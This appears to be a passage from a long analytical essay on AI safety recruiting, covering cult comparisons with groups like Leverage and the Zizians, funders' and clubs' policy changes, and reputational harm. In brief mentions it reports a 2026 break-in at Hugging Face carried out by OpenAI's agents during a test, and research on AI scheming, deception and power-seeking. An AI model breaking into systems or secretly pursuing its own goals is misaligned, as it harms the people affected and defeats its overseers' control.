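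| | Ordinary student groups | Bay Area AI safety scene | Leverage Research and Black Lotus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Set readings, and some organizers who avoid criticism, but members can read anything | Public argument online, often among people with similar assumptions | Leverage's research groups kept secrets from one another; Black Lotus's leader chose who answered objections |
| Relationships | Members keep their classmates, families and other friends | Some people live, date and socialize almost entirely within the scene | Leverage researchers lived together and mostly dated each other |
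| Money | Members pay little or nothing; some organizers receive pay | A few donors support many of the jobs | Leverage supplied work, housing and meals |
| Exit | Members stop coming | Nothing formally prevents it, but a person may lose a job, a home and friends together | Some former Leverage researchers felt helpless outside |

Student groups fall far short of these criteria. A retreat isolates people for a few days, and a paid organizer has a reason to keep agreeing, but members can skip the next meeting without losing anything important. Student presidents also graduate, so the groups have no supreme leader. The former president of Columbia's group criticized the movement on its own forum and received an apology. The accounts of selective reading lists and pressure to agree describe poor teaching, which can still mislead people.

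The Bay Area scene is harder to judge. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher there without close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Posting on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify. These arrangements make people depend on one another and can make outsiders feel unwelcome. But academics also often marry each other, and none of these arrangements puts anyone in charge of members' lives.

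Brennan writes that Yudkowsky, the obvious candidate for a leader, has stayed out of community organizing, discourages people from isolating themselves and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Brennan belongs to the community and is friendly toward it, but also reports plenty that embarrasses it. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in several of the troubled groups, told Brennan that rationalists do "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". That is a reasonable worry about judgment, but it is much weaker than a claim that one man gives the orders.

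The pressure can also come from the belief itself. The student who started the *Culturally Broken* discussion had written about crying over the coming destruction and dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment. Another participant said people get trapped by two thoughts, that the world will burn unless they give everything to preventing it and that they aren't good enough to help. A third had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when, in 2015, a senior member of the community said they probably weren't smart enough for the work. The senior member later admitted being wrong. This distress can arise without anyone controlling the person, so lists of cult traits that focus on a domineering leader would miss it.

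People could leave, however. One participant had given up on safety research, wished they had done so sooner, and was happy in a relaxed, well-paid machine learning job. Someone thanked them for trying and suggested other ways to contribute. This is hardly the shunning that Hassan describes, though a resentful ex-member might see the suggestion as a last attempt to recruit them.

### The groups where abuse is documented

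Brennan spoke to ten people who had been associated with groups around the rationalist community, and estimates that the community has produced perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners and clients. These ties made people unusually candid, but they also meant that Brennan was reporting on acquaintances.

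Leverage comes closest to meeting the four criteria. Its researchers tried to discover their real beliefs by resolving to be truthful and saying whatever came to mind. Someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Researchers put each other through sessions that could last six hours or more, and when someone had a breakdown, the organization took care of them. They came to rely on it for therapy, friendship and even handling their mail. Yet the interviewees blamed no single leader. One trainer who put others through exhausting sessions was having panic attacks because of her own sessions. Some research groups remained fairly normal, and those with practical goals, such as starting a cryptocurrency, tended to do better.

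Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, had a dominant leader, whom Brennan calls an alleged rapist. When a follower objected to something he had done, the leader would consult several people and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the follower, who didn't hear from the others. One former member did not deny the abuse but still valued having run a large building team there.

The most notorious group is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists. Brennan reports that six violent deaths have been linked to them. The writer Ian Leslie summarized some of the allegations in 2025. Maximilian Snyder allegedly killed Curtis Lind, who had survived an earlier attack, to stop him from testifying against members of the group. A Border Patrol agent and one Zizian died in a gunfight in Vermont, and police found another member's parents shot dead in Pennsylvania.

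Despite this violence, the Zizians are a poor example of control. Snyder had apparently never met the group's central figure and knew her mainly through her blog. Brennan thinks Snyder and others acted on an unusual theory of decision-making under which they should always escalate when threatened. But Brennan admits that this is speculation, because the group has no former members to interview. *Some thoughts on the cults LW had* also relies on other people's accounts.

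None of these groups was a campus course or an effort to recruit machine learning researchers, but Brennan suggests an indirect connection. People who believe that AI will soon end the world, and who can't get one of the few jobs trying to prevent it, may join any project that claims to help or spend years trying to fix their own minds to become useful. Those without money, work or family support find it hardest to leave. Brennan therefore asks rationalists to be realistic about who will get a job in AI safety and not to treat other lives as pointless. This advice matters much more for an unemployed 22-year-old who has moved to Berkeley than for a tenured professor, though recruiters have paid more attention to the risk of offending professors.

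### Using the comparison fairly

The comparison can help a critic notice things that a debate over the probability of extinction would miss, such as what happens to doubters, whether members have friends who disagree with them, and who pays for their housing. Brennan also warns about groups that spend many tense hours discussing their members' feelings and have no outside measure of success. Most student groups that study machine learning would probably not fit that description.

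The comparison misleads when it replaces the argument, as it did for Rosen, because a religious-sounding person can still be right about what an AI would do. Advocates also reply that campaigns about the climate or nuclear war have urgent warnings, moral appeals and devoted young members too. They are right, so these features can't show that AI safety is a cult. The features can still do harm in any of these causes, as when a climate campaigner wears people out or makes them feel guilty for taking a holiday.

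Journalists have explained the Zizians by describing where they came from. Read's *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* begins with a guide to rationalism. Although nearly every Zizian had some connection with rationalist ideas, almost no rationalists became Zizians, and Leslie notes that most were appalled. Brennan quotes an interviewee who suggested that rationalists may simply be "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people. Testing this would require comparing how many abusive groups form among rationalists and in other subcultures of similar size. Brennan doesn't attempt this, but notes that the Bay Area has long attracted groups obsessed with psychology.

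Once people have decided that a movement is a cult, almost anything can seem to confirm it. They may see a member who denies it as brainwashed and one who admits to some cultish habits as confessing. In the *Culturally Broken* thread, the student refused to discuss whether the community was a cult because they had already spent enough time on the question. A critic could see that refusal as closed-minded, but a person might also refuse because the accusation is tiresome. Advocates can make the same mistake when they treat every impressive new model as confirming their fears. Progress in AI supports Aaronson's prediction that AI would transform society, but it doesn't show that AI will escape control.

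The cult label can also make a bad group worse. Leverage researchers found that they had to defend or apologize for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have helped them. Brennan advises friends to keep in contact and talk about ordinary things.

More specific criticism gives researchers something they can act on. A 2025 paper, described in Transformer, raised the concern that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, might be repeating the mistakes of scientists who had seen too much language in the behavior of apes some 50 years earlier. According to the paper, a small, close-knit group wrote most of the scheming papers and already believed that very powerful AI might arrive soon, which could lead them to over-interpret their results. The paper treated the danger as serious and called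 for better evidence of it. Researchers who study scheming can respond by adding control experiments or asking skeptics to help design the next test.

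## What recruiters changed, 2023 to 2026

Many of the critics belonged to the movement or had recently left it, so recruiters heard the complaints early. They responded piecemeal, and some changes that look like responses had other causes. In the table, "conduct" means that recruiters did something differently. "Label" means that they did much the same thing under another name, and "presentation" means that they described it in other words.

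| Change | Who and when | Complaint it bears on | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI safety groups | Student organizers, mainly from 2022; funders by July 2025 | Conversion | Label, and some conduct |
| Advice against evangelizing | Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), 2022 | Conversion, blame | Guidance |
| No pay for undergraduate organizers | Open Philanthropy, from January 2025 | Money | Conduct |
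| Counting jobs, not engagement | Kairos, a nonprofit, by 2026 | Conversion | Conduct |
| Calls with experienced researchers | Vael Gates's Arkose, December 2023 to June 2025 | Conversion, language | Conduct, until it closed |
| Naming catastrophic risk without gloom | Organizers of campus AI safety groups | Language, blame | Presentation |

### Separate clubs

Student organizers began splitting AI safety groups from effective altruism groups mainly to get better results. *AI safety university groups*, an early case for this, argued that a reading group on AI could attract dozens of students, many of whom a general club about doing good would have missed. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, by an organizer who had run groups at Stanford and MIT, went further and argued that work on AI safety alone was generally more valuable than building up effective altruism.

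The split also addresses a complaint from readers of the Columbia essay, that clubs asked students an open question about how to do good and then steered them toward one answer. A student who joins an AI safety club at least knows what the organizers think matters.

In June 2023, Jessica McCurdy, who worked on CEA's support for university groups, made the case for caution in *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be*. She thought that students who knew little machine learning might annoy professors and lower the field's credibility, that some recruits might end up doing capabilities research, and that careful reasoning fit more naturally into an effective altruism course than an AI safety course. She hoped that within a year or two the top 5 to 15 universities for AI would have both a well-run safety group that worked with academics and an effective altruism group for people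 still comparing causes.

*AI safety university organizing* reports the opinions of organizers from 13 groups, after the number of such groups had grown from almost none to about 70. The organizers disagreed about whether groups needed to distance themselves from effective altruism. Some valued the shared motivation and staff. Others feared that each club would put off people interested in the other, or that effective altruism's reputation would affect how people saw the AI safety groups. Nine disagreed that joint social events with the campus effective altruism club were fine, and 3.5 agreed (the poll allowed half votes). They favored working with AI ethics clubs by 8 to 0.5, although some of the sharpest criticism of the movement had come from AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru.

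Funders later separated effective altruism groups from AI safety groups. From the start of 2025, Open Philanthropy sent effective altruism groups to CEA for funding. In July 2025 it handed most of its AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, announced the program that would support them. Kairos accepted only groups focused on AI safety or policy, matched organizers with experienced mentors and gave each group an initial $500. Organizers without their own legal entity would get a card with a spending limit instead of money in their bank accounts.

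Open Philanthropy said the handover was part of a general effort to move small grants elsewhere and that its view of the groups' value hadn't changed. Kairos said that total funding and the standard for getting it would stay about the same. A student running an AI safety club would have noticed more mentoring and different paperwork, but the handover wasn't a response to critics.

### Advice against pressure

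CEA warned organizers against pressuring people before the Columbia essay appeared. In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* (2022), McCurdy wrote that organizers' role was "to empower and enable talent, not to evangelize or persuade". She advised them to admit when they didn't know an answer, accept that some people would leave, and present the group as an opportunity, not a guilt trip. McCurdy had come to effective altruism through a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer that she called "very guilt trippy", but she thought guilt was usually a poor tactic. She listed a critical post, *Bad omens in current community building*, among those that had influenced her team.

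The same advice was to concentrate on the members most willing to act on the ideas, and to hold plenty of individual meetings and sessions for applying to 80,000 Hours. An organizer could follow all of it and still spend the free hour with Bob, who agrees, instead of Alice, who argues. McCurdy also asked for people who would reason deeply, which might favor Alice, but willingness to act is easier to see than deep reasoning. Ninety-seven universities had applied to the program that gave this advice, so it probably reached many organizers, though that doesn't show they followed it.

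CEA also looked into retreats, which the former Columbia president had called manipulative. Farestvedt (2024), in *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*, reviewed 15 of them as an intern. She interviewed 11 organizers and four attendees and read participants' surveys, which were usually filled in on the last day. The university retreats had a median of 15 people and a median cost to CEA of $2,061. She advised organizers to let participants join in at their own comfort level, and to try adding candles to a cheap venue before paying for an expensive one.

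Attendees mostly valued the friendships they made. Farestvedt thought these mattered to the movement because people who feel at home in a group stay longer, and people who stay are more likely to take what the movement considers impactful action. This is close to what the former president had worried about, though Farestvedt described it as a benefit. Someone who stays for their friends has a reason to keep quiet about doubts, as the Finnish data scientist had found, even though making friends isn't manipulation. A survey that people fill in before they leave is unlikely to detect this. The review's purpose was to get more value from each dollar, and it did not report whether anyone had felt pressured.

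Recruiters kept using the format. CEA's Uni Groups Team did drop a winter retreat for organizers in December 2024 to concentrate on mentoring and other work (*Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*, 2024). But Open Philanthropy had just recommended $496,000 for the Global Challenges Project's student workshops (*Global Challenges Project General Support*, 2024). In 2026 Kairos took over those workshops and expected to run six events of about 30 people each between June and November. It called short workshops the best method it knew for moving people who had already heard of AI safety into the field full-time. That is a good reason to run more of them, but it doesn't address the former president's objection.

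### Paying organizers

The clearest response to criticism concerned money. By 2023 CEA had stopped paying its own student stipends by default. Organizers had to ask for them, and CEA withheld some of the money until the end of the semester to check that they had done the work. Open Philanthropy paid far more, with grants of about $6.8 million from 2022 to 2024, according to its page on the *University Organizer Fellowship*.

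Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that the foundation would stop paying undergraduates to organize groups. Its surveys of organizers had found that the stipends increased their motivation and hours, and that a few would not have organized without them. But organizers also said that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the payments. Student clubs in other fields seldom paid their organizers. Rose wrote of spending "weirdness points" wisely, meaning that listeners will tolerate only so much strangeness, so a club with unusual ideas shouldn't also have to defend its stipends. He cited a 2022 warning about lavish spending by George Rosenfeld, who had since become his colleague.

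This was a real change in conduct, and it meant giving up stipends that Rose thought had worked. But it was limited, since Open Philanthropy kept paying graduate students and full-time staff, and covering food, retreats and sometimes office space.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the foundation was giving up good grants to look frugal. He argued that organizers used to be able to explain their pay simply by saying it was cost-effective. Now they would have to explain that their funder still believed this but feared newcomers would find the pay strange, even though the club's purpose was to teach newcomers about cost-effectiveness. He thought controlling your reputation at the expense of your principles "makes you seem more shady". Another commenter noted that the foundation's main donor seemed to have stopped funding Habryka's organization, and suggested reading his criticism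 in light of the wider conflict between the two.

Zach Stein-Perlman replied that a funder who counts side effects hasn't compromised any principle. If pay puts off the students a club wants to attract, it may not be cost-effective. This answers Habryka's point about waste. Rose partly addressed the point about candor by giving his reasons in public. An organizer who repeated them to a newcomer would not be hiding anything, though the conversation might be awkward.

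Others thought the change would hurt poorer students. After CEA explained the new arrangements, an organizer who ran a group alone called an Open Philanthropy grant a "game changer", because it hadn't seemed possible to study, organize and earn a living at once. Several people proposed paying by need or capping stipends at ordinary student wages, which was close to what the former Columbia president had suggested in 2023. This would have addressed much of the complaint about money without making the work harder for students who needed an income. CEA said it would consider paying part-time organizers again and asked for their views.

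### What Kairos counts

CEA used to count "highly engaged" students, and critics said this rewarded agreement. Kairos instead reported in 2026 that about 80 people had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff checked each case. Jobs are a better measure because they are easier to verify than attitudes. But Kairos decided which employers were "mission-aligned" enough to count, and the 80 would include anyone who would have taken such a job anyway. Kairos thinks its programs were mainly responsible for many of these hires, partly because many of the people had no contact with any other AI safety program.

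Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now take five to nine months to start having an impact, down from one to three years. It attributes this mainly to a greater sense of urgency, and mentions people who dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs. Recruiters who believe the danger is close will see these decisions as brave, but a critic might think they were made under pressure. Recruiters aren't the only source of the urgency, however. According to Kairos, many applicants said they became interested because of events such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

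Kairos is also piloting Talent Commons, a database through which organizations can share information about program participants and job applicants. *Bad omens* described organizers who kept notes on students without asking them. Kairos promises that people will be able to see everything on their profiles, add to it or leave the system. If it keeps that promise, that would address the complaint about secrecy, but the information would reach many more recruiters than before.

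### Approaching researchers again

Gates founded Arkose for people who already worked in machine learning, and it offered one-to-one calls to professors, doctoral students, and industry researchers and engineers. It began with three staff and funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety donor. Gates's 2022 emails had invited researchers to a study of their opinions without mentioning AI safety, whereas Arkose publicly said its purpose was to help people who wanted to get more involved in technical AI safety. It also kept a list of safety papers that readers could filter by topic, and asked machine learning experts to help check its resources. Both suited the preference for technical readings that Gates had found earlier.

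Arkose still approached people who hadn't asked. Of the 311 professionals it spoke to between December 2023 and June 2025, 179 came from emails to authors at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, whom it chose as the people most likely to benefit. When Arkose closed, it reported that 78% of those who gave feedback said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but only 52% of participants had given any. So roughly 126 people, about 41% of everyone who had a call, reported this effect. Those who gave no feedback might have answered either way.

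People also gave this feedback immediately after the call, before they had much time to act on what they'd heard and when they had the most reason to be polite. A reader asked whether Arkose had tracked later career changes or research. Those figures would be much more informative than the 78%, but the closing announcement doesn't include them.

Arkose, one of the more careful attempts to recruit researchers without offending them, shut in 2025 because it couldn't raise money. It had applied to all the major funders interested in such work and several smaller ones. Most gave little or no explanation, though Arkose had said in an earlier appeal that several funders told it that it was close to meeting their standard. When asked why the survey results hadn't persuaded funders, Arkose guessed that they might have worried that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off. In 2026 Coefficient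 Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Kairos $50 million for two years, mostly for programs that train students and other newcomers.

By then Gates had handed Arkose to Victoria Brook and joined FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. According to its staff page *Vael Gates*, Gates led the content of its events and worked with partners on specialized workshops. Such meetings could address the complaint about conversion by inviting researchers to discuss results instead of treating them as targets. But the page doesn't show who attended or whether anyone changed their work afterwards.

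Safety researchers were also writing for machine learning conferences, as David Krueger had urged in 2023. This addresses complaints about jargon and lack of rigor more than complaints about pressure. Submitting claims to expert reviewers changes what researchers do. Many of the academics Marius Hobbhahn met, however, had wanted to describe the same project in more respectable terms, which changes only the presentation.

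### Hendrycks keeps his distance

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had found the Bay Area effective altruists who work on AI risk "intellectually dissatisfying" since he began his doctorate at Berkeley. He thought they complained too much for what they contributed, had too much ego for their skill, and deferred too much to one another. He also thought they had long preferred armchair theorizing about deep learning to running experiments. He said he had worked near them because for a long time they were "the only game in town on AI risk", and he hoped that AI safety would outgrow effective altruism.

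He also disagreed with some of the movement's ethics. He gave weight to special obligations, such as those to family, and to what people deserve, and he rejected the strong form of longtermism. An effective altruist replied that many members shared his complaints about the Bay Area and that nobody had to accept strong longtermism to belong. On this view, he had mistaken one concentrated group for the whole movement. Another participant answered that people often leave a community because they dislike part of it, and guessed that the average established safety researcher gains nothing from identifying as an effective altruist.

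This makes the statement hard to interpret, because Hendrycks lost little by distancing himself and may have benefited. But his criticisms are specific, and similar ones had appeared in *Pragmatic AI Safety* in 2022. He objected to the people and their ideas but hadn't refused the donors' money. His center had accepted an Open Philanthropy grant in 2022, and its NeurIPS workshop had FTX sponsorship. Machine learning researchers who disliked the Bay Area scene might find him easier to listen to, but those who objected to the source of the money would have no reason to.

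### What a softer message leaves out

The organizers polled in *AI safety university organizing* also agreed, by 9 to 0.5, that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk. But they rejected, by 8 to 3.5, the statement that "You should be as truthful as possible in your outreach, including being ~doomy." The statement combined truthfulness with gloom, and some probably objected only to the gloom. They also agreed that groups could choose how to describe the danger, and one of their examples was "risks from advanced AI", which could mean almost any harm from AI.

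Two organizers at the University of Buenos Aires, one of whom commented on the poll, had at first played down catastrophe. They presented their course as an exploration of AI's risks and effects on society and left the rest to the readings. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular and found that AI safety was much bigger than she had expected. The organizer described this as a gradual realization. She may have welcomed it, but the same method could leave another professor feeling that the organizers had withheld the course's real subject.

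Some people inside the movement objected for a different reason. In a partly fictionalized account, one effective altruist described a retreat run by a group that had dropped effective altruism from its name. Three or four of the about 25 people there were vegetarian, though the writer would have expected most to be. A few took mild offense at a short talk on choosing a well-paid career in order to donate more. The retreat was almost all about AI, with a little on biosecurity.

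The writer feared that recruiters were hiding their reasons and would eventually forget them. For example, the most accessible reading on AI risk in a course by BlueDot Impact, a training organization, covered discrimination, copyright, privacy and faulty self-driving cars before what the writer considered the real risks. The writer had met several people with impressive credentials who finished the course without seeming to know that anyone worried about extinction. Presumably the plan was for them to find out after they had taken a job. The writer compared this to a politician who makes compromises to gain power and never gets round to using it.

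The writer admitted that moderation was working, since the organizations had better staff and more influence. A reader added that groups could also drift because they kept putting off using their influence, or because new staff brought different priorities.

This objection depends on what counts as relevant work. A student who joins out of concern about discrimination and goes on to study it hasn't lost anything, and Gebru would say the course had pointed the student in the right direction. But recruiters who wanted help preventing extinction have lost a recruit. The student is misled only if the recruiters knew what they wanted and let the student assume something else.

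Kairos now funds groups that Open Philanthropy used to fund, with money from Coefficient Giving, the new name for Open Philanthropy. An outsider could make the harsher charge that putting a new name over the same donors is concealment. But Kairos published these connections itself and thanked the foundation's staff for "substantially shaping" its strategy. A first-year student at a club meeting probably won't look them up, so the charge has more force against a campus group that never mentions its funder than against Kairos. Naming the funder on the group's website would answer the charge.

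80,000 Hours, which had long advised people on many causes, became more candid with recruits when it announced that it would concentrate on AI. Some effective altruists regretted this as the end of an open inquiry, but students who ask for its advice now have a better idea of what to expect.

### Campus groups in 2025 and 2026

AI safety groups have grown quickly. Kairos went from supporting 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. The latest round of its research mentoring program, SPAR, drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, though Kairos said many of the new ones were weaker.

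The groups have also become more selective. Organizers in the 13-group poll agreed by 9 to 2 that introductory courses should accept fewer than half of applicants. All agreed that groups should offer members-only events and remove inactive members. Many thought students should do the readings on paper during the session, since few did them at home. The organizers mostly rejected choosing talent over motivation alone, but selecting for ability may still have made it less tempting to pursue anyone who agrees. However, exclusive membership gives students something to lose if they leave, which was mostly not true of earlier clubs, where people simply stopped coming.

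*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* gives figures for one group. The group received over 160 applications in a year and ran its course in 16 cohorts of six to eight students, who met for 90 minutes a week. Fewer than 20% of participants, or at most about 25 people, became engaged members, but more than 90% of the current organizers and engaged members had taken the course. The figures don't show whether the other participants left persuaded, bored or annoyed.

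Some effective altruism clubs were much smaller. When Hazem Hassan arrived at the University of Pennsylvania, the club's online chat was empty. He told 34th Street Magazine that by 2024 all the former organizers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". He revived the club, which held its first general meeting in a student residence, with cheap pizza and a projector that wouldn't work. Before the interview, he looked up advice on the movement's forum about talking to journalists.

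Hassan had planned to become an entrepreneur and give his money away, but reading about AI made him consider a career in AI safety. Brian Berkey, a Wharton professor who has supported effective altruism since its early days, told the magazine that focusing on AI was terrible for the movement's image. He feared it would attract only the few people already preoccupied with extinction.

The 34th Street feature also describes more direct pressure at the Atlas Fellowship, a summer program for high-school students. On the last night, an instructor took a girl aside to argue that biology might explain why men did better in logical work. He set a timer and told her there was no pressure to stay once it went off, and by then she was crying. The argument was about sexism, not AI, and FTX's money had helped fund the program, so the incident is weak evidence about the clubs of 2026.

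Some of the language hasn't changed. When Hassan asked on the forum for help reviving the club, one commenter welcomed it as a "force multiplier" that would create "value-aligned, high-agency kids" for the movement. Hassan gave a similar reason for running it, but he also hoped it would be "a place for us to have fun".

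## How the bad impression lasted, 2023 to 2026

Researchers annoyed by a recruiter in 2022 were unlikely to notice that recruiters later changed. Open Philanthropy explained on a forum why it would stop paying undergraduate organizers, but few professors of computer vision read that forum. A single conversation can matter for months, because 51% of those who answered Vael Gates's follow-up reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Those conversations were friendly, but an unpleasant one might affect someone for just as long and also influence people who weren't there. This could happen in at least five ways, though the evidence for some is thin.

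### Advisers and reviewers

Professors who distrust AI safety advocates can steer students away from the subject or reject papers about it. An older LessWrong post describes a second-year doctoral student who wanted to move into safety research. The adviser disagreed with the student about how important it was to prepare safety measures for more advanced AI, and seemed unlikely to support the change. The student worried that no other professor would be receptive either. But nothing in the post suggests that the adviser had met a pushy recruiter, and the adviser may just have thought the work premature. Students can also struggle to find a supervisor for reasons unrelated to bad impressions. One forum commenter complained that many academics willing to supervise safety research were leaving for industry.

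The clearest case involving reviewers is a position paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They argued that an AGI trained like today's best models could learn to deceive people for higher reward, acquire goals that reach beyond its training, and seek power to achieve them. ICML rejected the paper. According to a sympathetic account on the Effective Altruism Forum, the reviewers liked it but the chair vetoed it as "too speculative". The account's writer thought the paper deserved a hearing but moved too fast from systems that have goals to systems whose goals are broad enough to threaten civilization. A chair with no opinion of recruiters could have had the same objection. ICLR, a conference of similar standing, later accepted the paper for 2024.

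No published account seems to show a professor discouraging a student or rejecting a paper because of how a recruiter had behaved. Such a decision would be hard to detect, because reviewers are usually anonymous and an adviser can cite the student's career as the reason.

### Stories about strangers

Many people know AI safety recruiters only by reputation. The Anchorage Daily News reprinted Nitasha Tiku's 2023 story about Stanford, so people in Alaska read that wealthy technology philanthropists were "recruiting an army of elite college students". Someone then posted a summary of the story's tone on the Effective Altruism Forum. It said the phrase "EA Kool-Aid" implied that the movement might be like a cult whose followers accept beliefs uncritically. Steve Luby, the Stanford epidemiologist, had used the phrase to say that people could worry about AI without joining anything. The summary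 had some basis, since his remark implies that some people do drink the Kool-Aid, but it shifted the emphasis from his independence to possible indoctrination.

Stories also change when people who know the movement well retell them. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky should have expected people to react badly when he raised the possibility of "nuking" data centers. Another replied that Yudkowsky had never recommended using nuclear weapons. He had written that countries should be willing to enforce an AI treaty by airstrike, even against a nuclear power that might retaliate. The first participant changed the word to "bombing". The accurate version is also alarming, but a machine learning researcher who hears the exaggerated one in conversation probably won't hear the correction.

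Advocates pick up impressions in the same way. A reader in that discussion had agreed that the movement was too quick to dismiss AI ethicists, but became undecided after hearing that ethicists had been uncooperative when alignment researchers approached them. The reader didn't give an example or claim to have been there.

Senior researchers can spread distrust through the press as well. In a 2023 interview for VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges 'hero scientist' narrative*, Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor whom Yoshua Bengio once supervised, warned against treating any one scientist's warnings as gospel and expressed concerns about effective altruism. A student who read it could become wary of the movement without ever meeting a recruiter. But students at Cho's university could also hear the opposite view from Samuel Bowman, who was encouraging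 colleagues there to take the risk seriously.

### One name for many groups

People use "AI safety" to describe campus clubs, street protesters, company researchers who test models, and academics who think extinction is unlikely, so a complaint about any of these groups can count against the others.

In 2023 thousands of people signed public letters about the dangers of AI. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), critics accused notable signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and some AI ethics researchers called them "X-riskers" or "Doomers". The paper groups the documents together as "Pause letters", but one of them, the statement that David Krueger started and the Center for AI Safety published, contains no call for a pause. It is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If academics writing about the dispute can confuse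 two letters, a busy researcher can easily mistake a doctoral student who offers to explain AI safety for a campaigner who wants to close the laboratory.

People within the movement worry about this too. One LessWrong commenter cringed at protests by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and compared the protesters to vegans walking into McDonald's covered in blood. The commenter feared that the public would associate everyone in AI safety with them. A PauseAI member replied that the protesters had only worn T-shirts, handed out leaflets, held signs, given speeches and chanted. The commenter apologized for being harsh, having lumped them in with people who behaved quite differently.

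The groups also offend people for opposite reasons. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* covers both safety researchers inside the leading companies and PauseAI US, whose organizing director, Felix de Simone, said climate campaigning had taught him "we shouldn't trust industry". An engineer might dislike AI safety because its protesters are hostile to the companies, while an academic might dislike it because so many of its researchers work for those companies.

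A narrow definition of AI safety can repel researchers whose work already counts as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that Wikipedia's article on AI safety starts with accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that this emphasis on existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety in other ways, and may make people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general. They describe a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere" in which some researchers question whether the AI safety community contributes anything distinctive.

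A review of 383 papers found that the most common concern was noisy or unusual data. This is partly because the reviewers searched for words beginning with "robust" and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many advocates publish. Still, many machine learning researchers were clearly doing safety work unconnected to the recruiters. Some might welcome the name "AI safety" if they didn't associate it with a movement they distrust.

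People who change movements can bring a bad reputation with them. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Someone who had a bad experience with an effective altruism club may recognize the same people under the new name. Safety and ethics researchers are also divided, so they have few chances to correct a bad impression by working together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one of the two communities.

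### Old impressions and new events

News can make an old encounter seem more significant. After FTX collapsed, a researcher who had thought the free dinners excessive could decide that they had been a warning sign. This is plausible, but no researcher seems to have publicly described it happening to them. The available evidence is about reputations. One Effective Altruism Forum user reported a lot of animosity at OpenAI and two large investment firms toward effective altruists, and feared that people would avoid the movement to protect their careers, but didn't trace the animosity to a particular event.

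The same event can also confirm opposite impressions. The Hugging Face break-in brought applicants to Kairos, but it could also harden a critic's dislike, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which people worried about AI safety had helped found.

### People who don't come back

Recruiters get most of their feedback from people who keep talking to them. Krueger says in *Diary of a Doomer* that he still doesn't know why strangers at conferences changed the subject when he mentioned extinction. They may have thought he was deluded, or they may just have wanted to talk about their own work.

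In a reader comment on Transformer, a self-described "normie", meaning someone from outside the movement's usual circles, wrote that people who join AI safety organizations without accepting "the doom thinking" are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". This complaint may never have reached the people concerned. The commenter named no organization, so nobody can check the claim, and no employer can tell whether it is about them.

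People who leave because they reject the arguments have more reason to write at length than people who found a recruiter smug at a poster session. In *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, someone who had considered AI the greatest threat to humanity for about a decade explains that the physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity changed their mind. The essay blames the movement's philosophy, not its members' behavior. Advocates who read such essays could overestimate how often people leave over philosophy.

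### What insiders blamed

Advocates seldom hear from people who left, so they have often asked one another what went wrong. In his 2024 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean asked about the community's mistakes.

Six interviewees wanted better communication with the wider world. Four thought that some voices pushed views that were too extreme or weird, and one explicitly disagreed. Their examples included Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go badly and the risk that PauseAI would put people off if it leaned further into protest. Krueger thought advocates were too afraid of sensational language, since a phrase like "AI might take over" gets attention and states the concern clearly. If an advocate failed to persuade a researcher at a conference, one of the four might think an extreme claim had frightened the researcher off, while Krueger might think the advocate had been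 too vague to be worth listening to.

Others blamed insularity and jargon. Of the eight who called the field insular, two meant its relations with AI ethics, two its lack of contact with universities, and two its neglect of other disciplines. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who thought like them. A LessWrong reader replied to the complaint about jargon that "x-risk" names an idea people need and that no other term would sound less strange. The reader thought advocates should work on their charm instead.

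Richard Ngo thought the movement was too inclined to seek power, through raising money, gaining influence in companies and governments, keeping information secret and recruiting high-school students. Each of these can have a good justification, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is sincere or just convenient, because the behavior is the same either way. Friendlier recruiters wouldn't remove that suspicion.

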